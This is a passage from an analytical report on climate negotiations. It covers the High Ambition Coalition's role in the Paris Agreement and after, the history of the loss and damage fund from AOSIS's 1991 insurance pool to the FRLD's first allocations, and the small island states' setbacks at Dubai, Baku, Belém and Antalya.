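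The opponents were also less united than before. After Durban, the Like-Minded Developing Countries formed to restore the unity of the G77 and defend the old division. Hirsch estimates the group had a core of about 15 members, including China, India and Saudi Arabia. By 2015 China had partly withdrawn, and other members were complaining of Saudi dominance.

De Brum's team made joining a personal commitment. Dean Bialek, a negotiator for the Marshall Islands, told King that new members had to come to the delegation's office, shake hands and look their hosts in the eye rather than join by e-mail. In the negotiating rooms, members supported one another's proposals before other delegations realised that they had coordinated.

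Brazil's decision to join mattered most because it belonged to BASIC, along with South Africa, India and China. China and India were resisting stricter transparency rules and reviews every five years, and progress on both had looked impossible. De Brum and Arias Cañete had courted Brazil's environment minister, Izabella Teixeira, throughout the year. The coalition's demands were easier for her to accept than for her BASIC partners, because Brazil had already pledged an absolute cut in emissions across its economy.

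This support helped the French presidency, which had to write a final draft that every government would accept. Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister and president of the COP, had asked Norway and Saint Lucia to broker a deal on the temperature goal. When they told him that a consensus text would have to leave out the most ambitious option, he strongly advised them to keep it in. Coalition members meanwhile gave him and his chief climate diplomat, Laurence Tubiana, constant informal briefings on how strong the alliance was. Brun argues that this created the "political space" for an ambitious final draft.

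Norway and Saint Lucia both belonged to the coalition's core group, and Fabius had chosen them with an ambitious treaty in mind. The presidency and the coalition were therefore working together to some extent, so their effects are hard to separate.

The walk into the plenary put pressure on anyone who still had doubts. Hirsch compares it to a triumphal march, held when many governments had not yet accepted the treaty. After the world had seen pictures of the walk, a late objector would have looked like an enemy of climate protection. The walk also reduced the risk for Fabius, because an objector would probably stand alone, as Nicaragua did.

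### Rival claims to have founded it

Arias Cañete told the press that the coalition was "the masterplan of Europe and its allies". Europe had been losing influence in the talks for years, and at the Lima COP of 2014 the United States and China had settled the final text between themselves and ignored the EU. He therefore had a motive to present Paris as a European success, though the Commission's meetings since 2011 give his claim some basis.

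Bialek dates the effort to July 2015, when de Brum started sounding out countries about a new kind of alliance. The High Ambition Coalition also credits the Marshall Islands with forming it, and its own history omits Hedegaard's earlier meetings.

A third theory is that American tactics deserve the credit. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer asked in *What's behind movement for 'high ambition' in Paris?* whether Washington had financed the group from the start, perhaps as a counterweight to India. At least two negotiators thought instead that the United States had manoeuvred its way into an existing group and then tried to lead it by naming it.

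The United States did not found the coalition, because the ministers had been meeting for months before it asked to join. The Europeans and the Marshall Islands share the credit for founding it. The Commission and Norway provided the money and organisation, but Robinson's advice shows that their plan lacked a leader from a country that climate change was harming, which they could not supply themselves.

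Brun calls the Marshall Islands a "moral superpower" because of that exposure, and also praises its exceptionally experienced minister and resourceful negotiators. Many other island states were in comparable danger, so exposure alone does not explain why the Marshall Islands led the coalition.

### How many members it had

The coalition counted supporters very loosely in its usual claim of "over 100 countries." By its own account, more than 30 ministers took part by the second week of the COP, representing groups made up of about 100 countries. Brun puts the core at about a dozen and says over a hundred countries "supported the messages" of the alliance. The EU's 28 member states and the 79 states that joined its call on 8 December already come to 107, although joining a call commits a state to much less than working in a coalition.

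Tuvalu's case shows how unreliable the count was. Its envoy, Ian Fry, attended the dinner on 6 December, and others considered him a member. When King asked him about it on the last night of the COP, Fry answered, "It's a self proclaimed group – we're not part of it".

The large powers joined late and conceded little. None of them had to promise further emission cuts. Arias Cañete insisted that the EU would not consider changing its climate targets before 2020, although those targets were designed for a less strict goal than the new one. Canada and Australia, which had obstructed earlier talks, became members in the final days. The United States accepted 1.5°C as an aspiration in return for a clause that ruled out liability for loss and damage.

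Joining did have a downside for Brazil, since it meant breaking publicly with its usual allies. Even a loose count of the coalition's members could influence a consensus negotiation, because delegates deciding whether to object had to guess how many others would also object, and the coalition's claims led them to expect few.

### Other explanations of the treaty

The coalition can claim credit for some of the treaty's content but much less for its existence, because some kind of agreement was likely before the coalition became public. Governments had decided in 2013 that each country would choose its own contribution, which removed the main reason to stay out. The United States and China had issued joint statements on climate in 2014 and 2015. By the time the COP opened, 186 of 196 parties had submitted a pledge.

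Jacobs (2016), in *High pressure for low emissions*, argues that civil society forced governments to act. His best example is the net zero goal. Farhana Yamin, a lawyer and veteran negotiator, proposed it in early 2013, when few people in the climate movement thought it achievable. Scientists, businesses and campaign groups took it up, and three million people signed a petition supporting it. In June 2015, G7 leaders agreed to phase out greenhouse gas emissions by the end of the century.

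In a postscript of March 2026, Jacobs disclosed that he had belonged to the small group that coordinated this campaign's strategy and raised philanthropic money for it. His argument explains less about the 1.5°C goal, for which he gives the vulnerable countries much of the credit. He writes that they became the dominant voice in Paris and would not sign a treaty without the 1.5°C goal. He also quotes a Filipino negotiator who described the coalition as "the ants moving the elephants".

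The islands had other allies too. The Inquirer reported that by the first week of the COP, 112 countries had backed the 1.5°C goal that the Climate Vulnerable Forum was promoting, so the High Ambition Coalition did not create the majority for it. The French draft of 9 December still offered three options, only one of which was a limit below 1.5°C.

France did much of the remaining work. It had invited heads of government to the start of the COP instead of the end, so they could give the talks momentum without disrupting the final bargaining as they had in Copenhagen. At meetings before the COP, it put ministers in small groups and asked them pointed questions they had not seen in advance. Brun also reports that French diplomats won over the strongest opponents of the ambitious options, including three G20 members, which Norway and Saint Lucia lacked the influence to do.

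In *Negotiating the Paris Agreement*, Jepsen, Lundgren and colleagues collected eleven accounts from people who had organised, negotiated or lobbied at the COP. They conclude that many causes together produced the agreement, and that earlier studies had paid too little attention to norms, skilful management and individual leaders. They find it highly implausible that governments would have agreed in 2015 without a chair who mediated between them, or without norms that deterred them from blocking a deal.

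This is sensible, but it does not show how much each cause mattered. Participants in a success also tend to remember their own part favorably. The accounts agree most closely that the coalition played a modest role, helping to keep strong options in the draft during the last week and making them harder to oppose. That was still a large achievement for a group led by the Marshall Islands.

### Kigali and the aviation talks

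In 2016 the EU and the Marshall Islands tried to use the coalition in two other negotiations. Earsom's *It's not as simple as copy/paste* compares the two, drawing on EU and coalition documents and about twenty interviews with officials.

The first concerned hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, chemicals used for cooling that can warm the climate thousands of times more than the same amount of carbon dioxide. Governments were negotiating limits on them under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. More than 100 parties wanted developing countries to freeze their use of HFCs in 2021. China proposed 2025 or 2026, the Gulf states 2028 and India 2031.

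The coalition met in Vienna in July, three months before the final session in Kigali, Rwanda. Kerry, Arias Cañete and Canada's environment minister attended. Members encouraged African and island states that rarely spoke in this forum to speak, so that delegates would hear from more than the countries resisting a deal. Officials from inside and outside the EU told Earsom that the coalition had helped build momentum for the Kigali Amendment, which set a freeze in 2024 for most developing countries.

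The second negotiation was at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, over a scheme for airlines to offset their emissions. In August 2016, ICAO's 36-state council endorsed a draft that postponed mandatory offsetting from 2021 to 2027. The coalition did not start campaigning until September. The Commission's lead climate negotiator called meetings of coalition members at the final assembly, and many delegates came, mostly because they did not know what the coalition was. An EU negotiator recalled that they "were surprised to find out they were considered to be members of it".

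Earsom identifies three conditions that were present for HFCs and absent in aviation:

- The members could act together in the forum. Micronesia had been proposing limits on HFCs since 2009 and had earned other delegations' respect. Small island states rarely attended ICAO meetings between its assemblies, and the offsetting scheme exempted them.
- The other negotiators cared about climate change. Many of those working on HFCs sat in the same ministries as the UN climate negotiators, whereas transport ministries sent most of the delegates to ICAO.
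- The coalition arrived before a single draft text had fixed the terms.

The comparison cannot show which condition mattered most, because it covers only two cases and all three conditions changed together. The evidence that the coalition influenced the Kigali Amendment is also fairly weak, since it rests on participants' impressions and the coalition's own press release.

The aviation case shows what the EU could achieve without much help from its partners. The EU had the same money, staff and coalition name as in Paris, and island delegates still gave moving speeches at the assembly. But small island states' exposure to harm gave them little influence there, because they had been largely absent from the council and the bodies where other governments settled the terms, and by the time they spoke the scheme was almost impossible to change.

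### The coalition in 2025 and 2026

The Marshall Islands still convenes the coalition, with support from Independent Diplomat, a non-profit that advises governments on diplomacy. The coalition now mainly produces joint statements. Fifty countries backed the one it launched at the 2021 Glasgow COP, half the number it claimed in Paris. The coalition believes this statement heavily influenced the Glasgow agreement's provisions on coal and adaptation money. It makes similar claims about later COPs, but offers little evidence for these claims on its website. It also works with two sister coalitions, one on shipping and one on nature.

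In September 2025, ministers from the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Grenada spoke for the High Ambition Coalition in *UNGA80*, a statement issued during the UN General Assembly. Before the Belém COP that November, the coalition tried to win back Brazil, its most valuable recruit. Its *Open Letter to President Lula* reminded him that his country had shifted momentum toward the 1.5°C goal ten years earlier.

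At COP31 in Antalya, the coalition held a press conference on the opening day, 9 November 2026. Jess Gasper, a Marshallese minister, told reporters that the 1.5°C limit was in serious danger. According to ETV Bharat's *COP31 Kicks Off Amid Calls For Urgent Climate Action* (2026), delegates called for policies that followed the latest science, a return to 1.5°C as quickly as possible after any overshoot, and priority for the most vulnerable countries. In its written statement, *COP31 Must Respond to Overshoot* (2026), the High Ambition Coalition blamed fossil fuels for both the climate crisis and an energy crisis.

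In 2015, Tuvalu's envoy had denied belonging to the coalition, but now a Tuvaluan minister spoke at its press conference. The United States had sent no official delegation for the second year running. When asked how the COP could succeed without the United States, Gasper said American states and cities could still act, according to Samoa News' *COP31* (2026).

In Antalya, the Marshall Islands and the EU both objected to the final cover text, which did not mention fossil fuels, as Mail & Guardian reported in *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Their objections helped to stop a text they considered too weak, but they could not get a stronger one adopted. They had done so in Paris, where the United States and Brazil supported them and the presidency wanted the same result.

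## The loss and damage fund, from the 1991 insurance proposal to the first grants

AOSIS asked for money to cover climate losses long before it asked for a 1.5°C limit. On 9 December 1991, while governments were still drafting the Convention, Vanuatu tabled AOSIS's *An Insurance mechanism for the consequences of sea level rise* (1991). It proposed that industrialised countries pay into an International Insurance Pool, which would compensate small island and low-lying developing states for damage from rising seas. The parties took almost 31 years to agree on a fund for climate losses, and by mid-November 2026 that fund had not paid out any money.

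### The insurance pool of 1991

Contributions to the pool would have been compulsory. AOSIS took its formula from the Brussels Supplementary Convention of 1963, under which governments jointly top up the compensation for victims of a nuclear accident. That treaty divided the bill half by national income and half by the power of each country's reactors. AOSIS kept the first half and replaced reactor power with carbon dioxide emissions:

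*Country's share = ½ × (its GNP ÷ all contributors' GNP) + ½ × (its CO₂ emissions ÷ all contributors' CO₂ emissions)*

The total to be shared out was an agreed percentage of the contributors' combined gross national product (GNP), a measure of national income. AOSIS left that percentage blank. To use invented numbers, suppose three contributors with a combined GNP of $1,000 billion agreed on 0.1%. The total would be $1 billion.

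| Country | GNP | CO₂ emissions | Share of the levy | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $600 billion | 500 million tonnes | ½ × 60% + ½ × 50% = 55% | $550 million |
| B | $300 billion | 200 million tonnes | ½ × 30% + ½ × 20% = 25% | $250 million |
| C | $100 billion | 300 million tonnes | ½ × 10% + ½ × 30% = 20% | $200 million |

Country C earns a tenth of the income but pays a fifth of the levy because it emits so much. Relative to its GNP, it pays more than twice as much as A or B.

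AOSIS argued that the formula would encourage industrialised countries to cut their emissions, but the incentive was weaker than it looks. If C alone halved its emissions, its share would fall to about 14%, and A and B would make up the difference. If all three halved their emissions, none would save anything on this first levy, since its size depended on GNP. They would all benefit only if the cuts slowed sea level rise, because the whole scheme depended on its rate.

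Countries would start paying no sooner than ten years after the Convention took effect, and only if the rate of global sea level rise had reached an agreed figure. If it had not, the authority running the pool would check again every five years. An island state could claim a year after the rate and total amount of global rise had both passed set levels and the sea along the insured coast had risen by a set amount. AOSIS left all these thresholds for later negotiation as well.

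The delays made the scheme cheaper because money set aside early would earn interest before it was needed. AOSIS noted that the first claim might be decades away. At a real interest rate of 5%, it calculated, a fund would grow to 4.3 times its original size in 30 years and seven times in 40. At that rate, a government that expected a bill in 2002 could cover it by saving three-fifths of the amount in 1992.

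The pool would have covered only sea level rise, because scientists could not yet prove that warming was making storms worse. But AOSIS wanted a broad measure of what a state could lose, including losses that ordinary insurance would mostly leave out. When the sea covers a small island with hardly any economy, the inhabitants lose their homeland, and the state may also lose the 200-mile fishing and mining zone around it.

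Other terms resembled those of a normal insurance policy. The authority would ask whether a claimant could reasonably have prevented the damage, considering whether it had the money to do so. It would pay nothing for property that a commercial insurer covered. If valid claims exceeded the pool, each claimant would get only part of its claim.

Under this design, a claimant had to show a loss from sea level rise, and the formula determined who paid. The islands would not have had to prove whose emissions had caused the flooding, which is the hardest step in any lawsuit over climate damage. However, the text referred to compensation and borrowed its formula from a treaty on liability, and both words alarmed industrialised countries for the next thirty years.

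Ten days after Vanuatu tabled the scheme, the UN committee drafting the Convention printed it as a bracketed annex in its *Consolidated working document* (1991). It stayed in the draft until the last negotiating session, in New York in May 1992. According to Wilford, in *The insurance scheme proposed by AOSIS*, negotiators then removed every substantive annex because they had too little time to agree on details before the Rio summit. Some countries outside AOSIS also thought that a framework treaty should not contain such mechanisms.

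The Convention that governments signed in Rio kept only a reference to insurance. Article 4.8 requires parties to give "full consideration" to the actions, including insurance, that vulnerable developing countries need, and it lists small island countries first among them, but it does not oblige anyone to pay for insurance. Wilford reports that the AOSIS countries meant to bring back a fully researched scheme when the parties negotiated protocols on finance.

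### The dispute over one word in Warsaw

By 2008 AOSIS had expanded the insurance pool into a mechanism with three parts, as *Reading Between the Red Lines* (Burkett, 2016) describes. The first part, insurance, would help countries share the risk of severe weather. The second would pay for rehabilitation and compensation for losses that build up slowly, such as those from sea level rise. The third would help governments assess and manage risks. AOSIS considered the parts interdependent, but donors were far more willing to discuss the third than the second.

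The Cancún COP of 2010 started a work programme on loss and damage, and the Doha COP of 2012 promised an institution by the following year. When delegates met in Warsaw in November 2013, Typhoon Haiyan had just devastated part of the Philippines.

The dispute in Warsaw was over where the new loss and damage body would sit in the UN climate regime. Developing countries wanted loss and damage to become a third pillar of the Convention, beside cutting emissions and adapting to climate change. The United States insisted on putting the body under the existing adaptation framework because it feared the legal and financial consequences of a separate pillar. Zhu's *Warsaw establishes international mechanism for loss and damage* describes the final hours, when the argument had narrowed to the word "under".

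Fiji, speaking for the G77, told the plenary that it accepted every word of the draft except that one. Nauru, for AOSIS, called it a red line for the islands too, and Nepal, for the LDC Group, asked the parties to delete the word. Canada then proposed a 15-minute break, which turned into an hour-long huddle around the American envoy, Todd Stern, and Fiji's negotiator, Sai Navoti.

The final text kept the word "under." In return, the parties agreed to review the mechanism's structure and mandate in 2016 and added a line acknowledging that loss and damage "in some cases involves more than" what adaptation can reduce. Zhu, writing for the Third World Network, reports that many parties believed they had established the third pillar, but the text does not support that reading. The Philippines pointed out in its closing statement that a body confined to adaptation and risk management could do little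 for recovery after a disaster.

The decision, UNFCCC's *Warsaw international mechanism for loss and damage associated with climate change impacts* (2013), gave the mechanism three tasks: to improve knowledge, to coordinate the organisations already working on the subject, and to "enhance" action and support. It set up an interim executive committee with two representatives from each of five existing UN climate bodies. It asked developed countries to provide finance in line with earlier decisions but gave no amount, and it made the secretariat's work on the mechanism depend on whether money was available.

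After 22 years, the islands had an institution for loss and damage but no fund. AOSIS had held out with the support of the whole G77 and gained a better preamble and a review.

### Article 8 and paragraph 51

Before the Paris COP of 2015, AOSIS and the LDC Group insisted that the new treaty deal with loss and damage separately from adaptation. Developed countries, above all the United States, would not accept anything that could lead to liability. Burkett thinks both sides largely kept to these positions, and the treaty shows how they could.

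The islands got Article 8, which recognises the importance of "averting, minimizing and addressing" loss and damage. Under its operative sentence, parties "should", rather than "shall", strengthen understanding, action and support "on a cooperative and facilitative basis". The article also placed the Warsaw mechanism under the authority of the parties to the Paris Agreement.

The United States got paragraph 51 of the COP decision adopting the treaty, in which the parties agree that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". The paragraph also had a domestic purpose, since a treaty that exposed the United States to claims would have needed approval from a hostile Senate.

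Paragraph 51 governs only how to read Article 8. It does not mention other rules of international law, so a state could still seek reparation under those rules. Island states later took that argument to the World Court. The paragraph also does not prevent governments from giving money voluntarily.

But the treaty provides no such money. Article 9, on finance, covers only emission cuts and adaptation. A draft of 5 December still contained bracketed promises of support for loss and damage, but negotiators dropped them in the second week. Australia opposed a proposed facility for people displaced by climate change, and negotiators reduced it to a task force that would write recommendations.

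Burkett considers the separate article a real gain because loss and damage could now have its own management and funding. That proved correct, but only seven years later. Not all of the islands' allies in Paris had made money a priority, and a loss and damage fund was not among the demands that members of the High Ambition Coalition shared.

### Refusal in Glasgow, agreement in Sharm el-Sheikh

At the 2021 COP in Glasgow, the G77 proposed a finance facility for loss and damage. The United States and the EU refused and agreed only to the Glasgow Dialogue, a series of discussions about funding that would run until 2024 with no obligation to produce a result.

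AOSIS could in theory have blocked the Glasgow agreement, but it would then have lost the provisions on 1.5°C and coal and still had no facility. Scotland broke with other rich countries by promising £2 million for loss and damage, and Denmark followed in September 2022 with about $13 million. These amounts were tiny, but they made it harder for the others to argue that such payments would lead to unlimited claims.

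Pakistan, which emits around 1% of the world's greenhouse gases, chaired the G77 in 2022. That summer, floods there killed more than 1,700 people, affected about 33 million and caused some $30 billion in damage and economic losses. Its diplomats could therefore speak both for the whole G77 and as recent victims, which neither AOSIS nor the LDC Group had been able to do.

The G77 asked for loss and damage funding to be on the agenda of COP27 in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, in November 2022. Parties adopt the agenda by consensus, so the United States or the EU could have blocked the item. After two days of talks that delayed the opening, they agreed to include it. In return, the Egyptian presidency stated that the discussions would not involve liability or compensation, and the parties gave themselves until 2024 to decide.

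Negotiators reached agreement in two weeks. The EU changed its position first. On the night of 17 November its climate chief, Frans Timmermans, offered to support a fund if the money went only to the most vulnerable countries, if more governments paid in, and if the COP agreed to stronger emission cuts. The second condition was aimed mainly at China, which the Convention still classes as a developing country.

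The EU changed its position partly because it wanted the support of the islands and the least developed countries in the argument over emissions, which would be hard to win while refusing what they most wanted. Its offer might also have split the G77, because a fund restricted to small islands and the poorest countries would have suited AOSIS and the LDC Group but excluded Pakistan.

The two groups did not take the narrower offer. Their main contribution in Sharm el-Sheikh was to stay with the G77 when they could have gained by leaving. If they had left, the United States could have argued that developing countries disagreed among themselves about the fund.

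After the EU changed its position, the United States was the most prominent country still opposed. John Kerry, its climate envoy, had said repeatedly that his government would not accept a legal structure tied to compensation or liability. The draft text included no such structure and did not oblige the United States to pay. Republicans, who were unlikely to approve climate aid, had just won the House of Representatives, so the Biden administration had little money to promise. Accepting the fund probably looked less damaging than taking the blame if the COP collapsed. The Americans agreed on 19 November, and the COP adopted the decision early the next morning.

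The decision established a fund "for responding to loss and damage" to assist developing countries that are "particularly vulnerable" to climate change, a term it did not define. A committee would work out over the next year who would pay, who could apply and who would run the fund, so governments had made almost no financial commitments.

The islands won a fund for their losses, but the COP did very little to reduce those losses. The EU did not get the emission cuts it had asked for, and AOSIS had also wanted stronger language on emissions. The cover decision set no date for global emissions to peak and left out a proposal from India, supported by about 80 countries, to phase down all fossil fuels.

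The influence of the affected countries explains much of why loss and damage reached the agenda, but less of the final agreement, which also depended on the G77's size and the EU's own aims. Timing also mattered, since delegates in 2022 had the Pakistani floods in mind. Delegates in Warsaw in 2013 had Typhoon Haiyan in mind, however, and that conference did not create a fund. The biggest change between the two conferences was that the EU, one of the main donors, now wanted something from the vulnerable countries.

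### The design settled in 2023

The committee had 14 members from developing countries and ten from developed ones. It met five times in 2023. The fourth meeting, in Aswan, ended without agreement, mainly because the United States and other donors wanted the World Bank to host the fund.

Developing countries objected to the World Bank's fees, to its habit of lending instead of giving grants, and to the influence of the United States, its largest shareholder. At an extra meeting in Abu Dhabi in November, they accepted the bank as host for an initial four years, on the condition that the fund's own board would choose its director and set its policies. Countries outside the bank also had to be able to apply, and governments had to be able to receive money directly, without going through a UN agency.

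The donors won the argument about obligations. The text "urges" developed countries to provide support and "encourages" others to do so voluntarily. It has no formula and no target for the fund's size. COP28 in Dubai adopted the package on its opening day, 30 November 2023, and governments began announcing pledges within minutes.

The islands and the least developed countries obtained a guaranteed minimum percentage of the money, which the board would set, and reserved seats on that board.

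| Board members | Seats |
|---|---|
| Developed countries | 12 |
| Africa | 3 |
| Asia-Pacific | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 |
| Small island developing states | 2 |
| Least developed countries | 2 |
| Other developing countries | 1 |

The finished fund differs from the 1991 pool in nearly every financial respect.

| | AOSIS's pool, 1991 | The fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Industrialised countries, by compulsory levy | Any government that chooses to |
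| How much each pays | Set by the formula | Each donor decides |
| Who can receive money | Small island and low-lying developing states | All particularly vulnerable developing countries |
| What it covers | Damage from sea level rise | Losses from sudden disasters and slow changes |
| How a country gets money | A claim against an insured value | A proposal for a project |
| What determines the budget | The claims expected in the next period | The money donors have provided |

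The fund covers more kinds of harm in more countries than AOSIS had proposed. It lacks the proposal's compulsory levy and its link between a country's losses and what it receives.

### Pledges, requests and the first allocation

Twenty-seven countries had pledged $822 million to the Fund for responding to Loss and Damage (FRLD) by 15 March 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. The newspaper lists the United Arab Emirates ($100 million), Germany ($98 million), France ($53 million) and the United Kingdom ($52 million) as the largest contributors. The UAE had no obligation under the Convention to provide climate finance, so the EU got at least one of the new donors it wanted.

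The pledges have grown slowly since the first announcements in Dubai. *Outcomes of first Philippine-hosted Loss and Damage Fund Board meeting not enough* (2024), a statement by the Philippine campaigners Aksyon Klima Pilipinas, put them at nearly $750 million in December 2024, so they rose by only about a tenth in the following 15 months. The new global finance goal that governments agreed in Baku a few weeks before that statement contained no target for loss and damage. In March 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the United States from the fund's board.

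Pledges also take time to be paid. The Hindustan Times puts total grant contributions at $630 million, while Brandon Wu of the charity ActionAid USA said in July 2026 that the fund had received less than $500 million, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2026).

The board decided to start with a trial phase, the Barbados Implementation Modalities, with a budget of $250 million and grants of $5 million to $20 million per project. *The Fund for responding to Loss and Damage Launches Call for Funding* (FRLD, 2025) announced that applications would be open for six months from 15 December 2025. By the deadline, 119 countries had submitted 176 requests worth about $2.8 billion.

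In July 2026 the board met in Manila and raised the budget to $342 million, with at least half guaranteed to small island and least developed countries, according to FRLD (2026). The budget covers about 12% of what countries had requested. At the average request of $15.9 million, it would pay for around 21 projects. The guaranteed half would pay for ten or eleven, shared among the more than 70 countries in those two groups.

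The board had been expected to approve its first four projects at that meeting, in Haiti, Jamaica, Nigeria and Ivory Coast. Instead it put off all decisions until its next meeting, in Manila in December 2026. Pakistan's board member, Ali Tauqeer Sheikh, told Dawn that almost 100 of the requests had arrived on the last day and that the staff had reviewed only a handful. Harjeet Singh, who campaigns for a larger fund, said that the four projects would have used about 30% of the original budget and that the board hesitated to spend so much before seeing the other proposals.

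That was a reasonable concern, because approving the earliest applications would have favoured governments with the staff to write them quickly. The delay also looks less unusual compared with the Green Climate Fund, the UN's main fund for emission cuts and adaptation, which approved its first projects five years after governments created it. Still, the delay was hard on countries that had already rebuilt with borrowed money or were waiting to rebuild.

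A harder test of the procedure came in August 2026, when rock and ice broke off a glacier on Nepal's Langtang Lirung mountain and sent floods down the Trishuli river system. Down To Earth (2026), an Indian environmental magazine, reports at least 1,451 people dead and 5,745 missing. Nepal wrote to the fund on 31 August to ask for a rapid decision outside the normal application round.

The board held its first emergency meeting on 22 October and set aside $20 million for Nepal, plus $1.6 million in fees for the organisation overseeing the project. It had never before reserved money for any country. Nepal's finance minister, Swarnim Wagle, called it "very welcome" that the board had met in response to his government's letter and committed the money, according to CNA's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid*. Singh complained that it had taken seven weeks and "relentless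 pressure".

A country can request at most $20 million for one project, which is 0.4% of the $4.77 billion that Nepal's government expects to need for recovery. Nepal must submit a full proposal before it receives the money. Singh said board members from developed countries had supported the decision but insisted that it should not set a precedent.

The board's co-chairs were also cautious when they spoke to AFP around the opening of COP31 in November. Camila Minerva Rodríguez Tavárez of the Dominican Republic said the fund does not provide emergency or humanitarian aid and was still working out what it could add between immediate relief and long-term recovery. Georg Børsting of Norway said no single fund could ever meet all the demand. AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026), which reported their comments, confirmed that the fund had not yet disbursed anything.

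| Money for loss and damage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Projected losses in developing countries, per year by 2030 | $200–400 billion |
| Requests in the first round | $2.8 billion |
| Pledges to the fund | $822 million |
| Budget for the first round | $342 million |
| Set aside for Nepal, with fees | $21.6 million |
| Paid out by mid-November 2026 | Nothing |

The Philippine environment secretary, Raphael Lotilla, cited the range for projected losses when he opened an earlier board meeting, according to the Daily Tribune's *Lotilla calls for stronger support for climate-vulnerable countries* (2025). The estimate is rough, and nobody expects the fund to cover all the losses. But even at the low end, one year's losses would be more than 240 times everything donors have pledged since 2023.

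### Who controls the money

Developing countries hold 14 of the 26 seats on the fund's board, which AFP describes as dominated by their representatives. Under the fund's rules, the board decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a four-fifths majority of those voting. With all 26 members voting, a decision needs 21 votes, so the developing countries would have to win over seven of the 12 members from developed countries. Any six members can block a decision, so the four members for small islands and least developed countries would need two allies to block one.

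The size of the fund's budget matters more than votes on its board, and the board cannot vote to increase it. The board can ask for contributions, but each government decides at home what to give, usually through a finance ministry and a parliament that need nothing from Tuvalu. In a COP plenary, the islands can refuse consent to a text that larger countries want, but they have nothing comparable to withhold when a parliament sets its budget.

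The 1991 scheme would have solved this problem by making payment a treaty obligation. Developed countries' combined income is now roughly $60 trillion a year, so a single levy of 0.01% would raise about $6 billion, seven times the total pledged to the fund. The parties would still have had to agree on the percentage, and a government could have left the treaty or refused to pay. But refusing would have broken a rule, and no rule requires donors to give today.

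Donors would reply that they were never going to accept a compulsory levy, so the only alternative to a voluntary fund was no fund. The record from 1992 to 2021 supports this claim. A voluntary fund can also grow if it shows that it spends money well, which is one argument for letting the board take its time over the first grants.

The vulnerable countries do have some control over how the board divides the money it receives. The reserved half is worth at least $171 million in the first round, and larger countries with bigger administrations might have won more of it in an open competition. Public pressure has also changed the board's procedure once so far, in Nepal's case.

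Campaigners told Dawn that unresolved issues with the World Bank, which hosts the fund, were slowing it down, though one board member dismissed these as "teething problems". The campaigners also complained that the board had postponed its strategy for raising money. In its release on the same meeting, the FRLD described progress on the strategy's first stage, which is meant to keep the trial phase going until the fund has a permanent way of working.

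The board plans its first formal fundraising round for 2027, according to News Ghana's *Loss and Damage Fund Approves US$250 Million for Climate-Hit Nations*. Donors will again choose how much to give, but the United States will no longer be on the board.

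## Summits that went against the islands: Dubai, Baku and Antalya

The Dubai COP of 2023 began by adopting the design of the loss and damage fund. It ended with a decision on fossil fuels that the president gavelled through while the AOSIS delegates were outside the hall. The islands went along with that decision, then with a finance goal they thought too low, and then with a text that left out fossil fuels. In Antalya in 2026, many of them refused to go along.

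### The gavel in Dubai

The Dubai decision concluded the first global stocktake, the five-yearly review of collective progress that governments agreed on in Paris. AOSIS wanted it to commit countries to phasing out fossil fuels. Cedric Schuster of Samoa, who chaired the group, said during the talks that the islands would not "sign our death certificate" by accepting less, according to The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. The final text called on countries to "transition away" from fossil fuels, wording that producer countries approved of.

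AOSIS members were still coordinating their position when the president adopted the text. Anne Rasmussen, the group's lead negotiator, came in and told him that the islands "were not in the room". In her speech, *An Incremental Advance when Exponential Change is Needed* (Rasmussen, 2023), she raised these objections:

- The text cited the science but did not even invite countries to let their emissions peak by 2025.
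- The transition away from fossil fuels covered only energy systems.
- The text endorsed technologies that could undermine efforts to cut emissions.
- The paragraph on subsidies was full of loopholes and would not end them.
- The presidency had ignored repeated requests to move one paragraph to the preamble. Rasmussen put on record that, in AOSIS's view, it did not affect the special status of small islands and least developed countries.

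The decision stood because an absent delegation cannot state an objection. Without the AOSIS members, as many as 159 parties could still have been in the hall, more than enough for a quorum. Rasmussen did not ask the president to reopen the decision.

It is unclear whether AOSIS would have blocked the text if its delegates had been in the hall. Rasmussen said she was giving the speech that AOSIS had planned to give before the adoption, and it contains many complaints about the text but no refusal to accept it. The president could still have checked whether the group most exposed to the outcome was present. But 39 governments need time to agree on a position, and in Dubai this kept them out of the hall when the text was adopted.

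### The finance goal in Baku

In Baku in November 2024, governments had to replace the goal of $100 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries. AOSIS wanted the new goal to include floors (minimum amounts) for the most vulnerable countries, tied to the money that developed countries would provide. In its statement to the *"Qurultay"*, an open meeting during the conference, AOSIS called this one of its main red lines. It rejected an alternative goal based on total investment, which it said would shift the burden to the countries least responsible for climate change.

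According to press reports at the time, AOSIS and LDC Group delegates walked out of a finance meeting near the end of the conference and later returned. Governments then agreed on a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, without the floors. The walkout drew attention to the two groups, but it is hard to trace any concession to it.

In *COP29 Closing Plenary*, Schuster (2024) announced that AOSIS was joining the consensus despite its concern about the lack of willingness to meet vulnerable countries' needs. He called the outcome on emission cuts "empty and low-ambition", but ended by thanking the president for a "balanced package". A year later the G77 was still calling $300 billion insufficient, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 11 November 2025* (2025).

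AOSIS and the LDC Group had enough members to deprive the conference of its quorum. But staying away would have left them with no new goal, which would have hurt the islands more than the donors. A walkout puts pressure on others only if they believe that those leaving would prefer no agreement.

The islands compromised again at the 2025 COP in Belém. They had proposed an annual process to respond to the gap between countries' pledges and the 1.5°C goal, but the outcome did not include it. The World Resources Institute (WRI), an American research organisation, reports that opposition from oil-exporting states also blocked a roadmap away from fossil fuels. In return, developing countries got a target to triple adaptation finance by 2035. AOSIS's *COP30 Concludes with Essential Progress to Limit Climate Action* (2025) described the deal as "imperfect, but necessary for progress". Brazil, which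 held the presidency, said it would develop the roadmap outside the formal talks.

### How fossil fuels disappeared from the Antalya draft

Turkey hosted COP31 and Australia led its negotiations. The two presidencies wanted a cover decision, which they called the Antalya Pact. Their first draft mentioned fossil fuels, but the Arab Group and Russia rejected it. By Thursday 19 November, the day before the conference was due to end, a second draft had dropped every mention of fossil fuels, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Verdict*.

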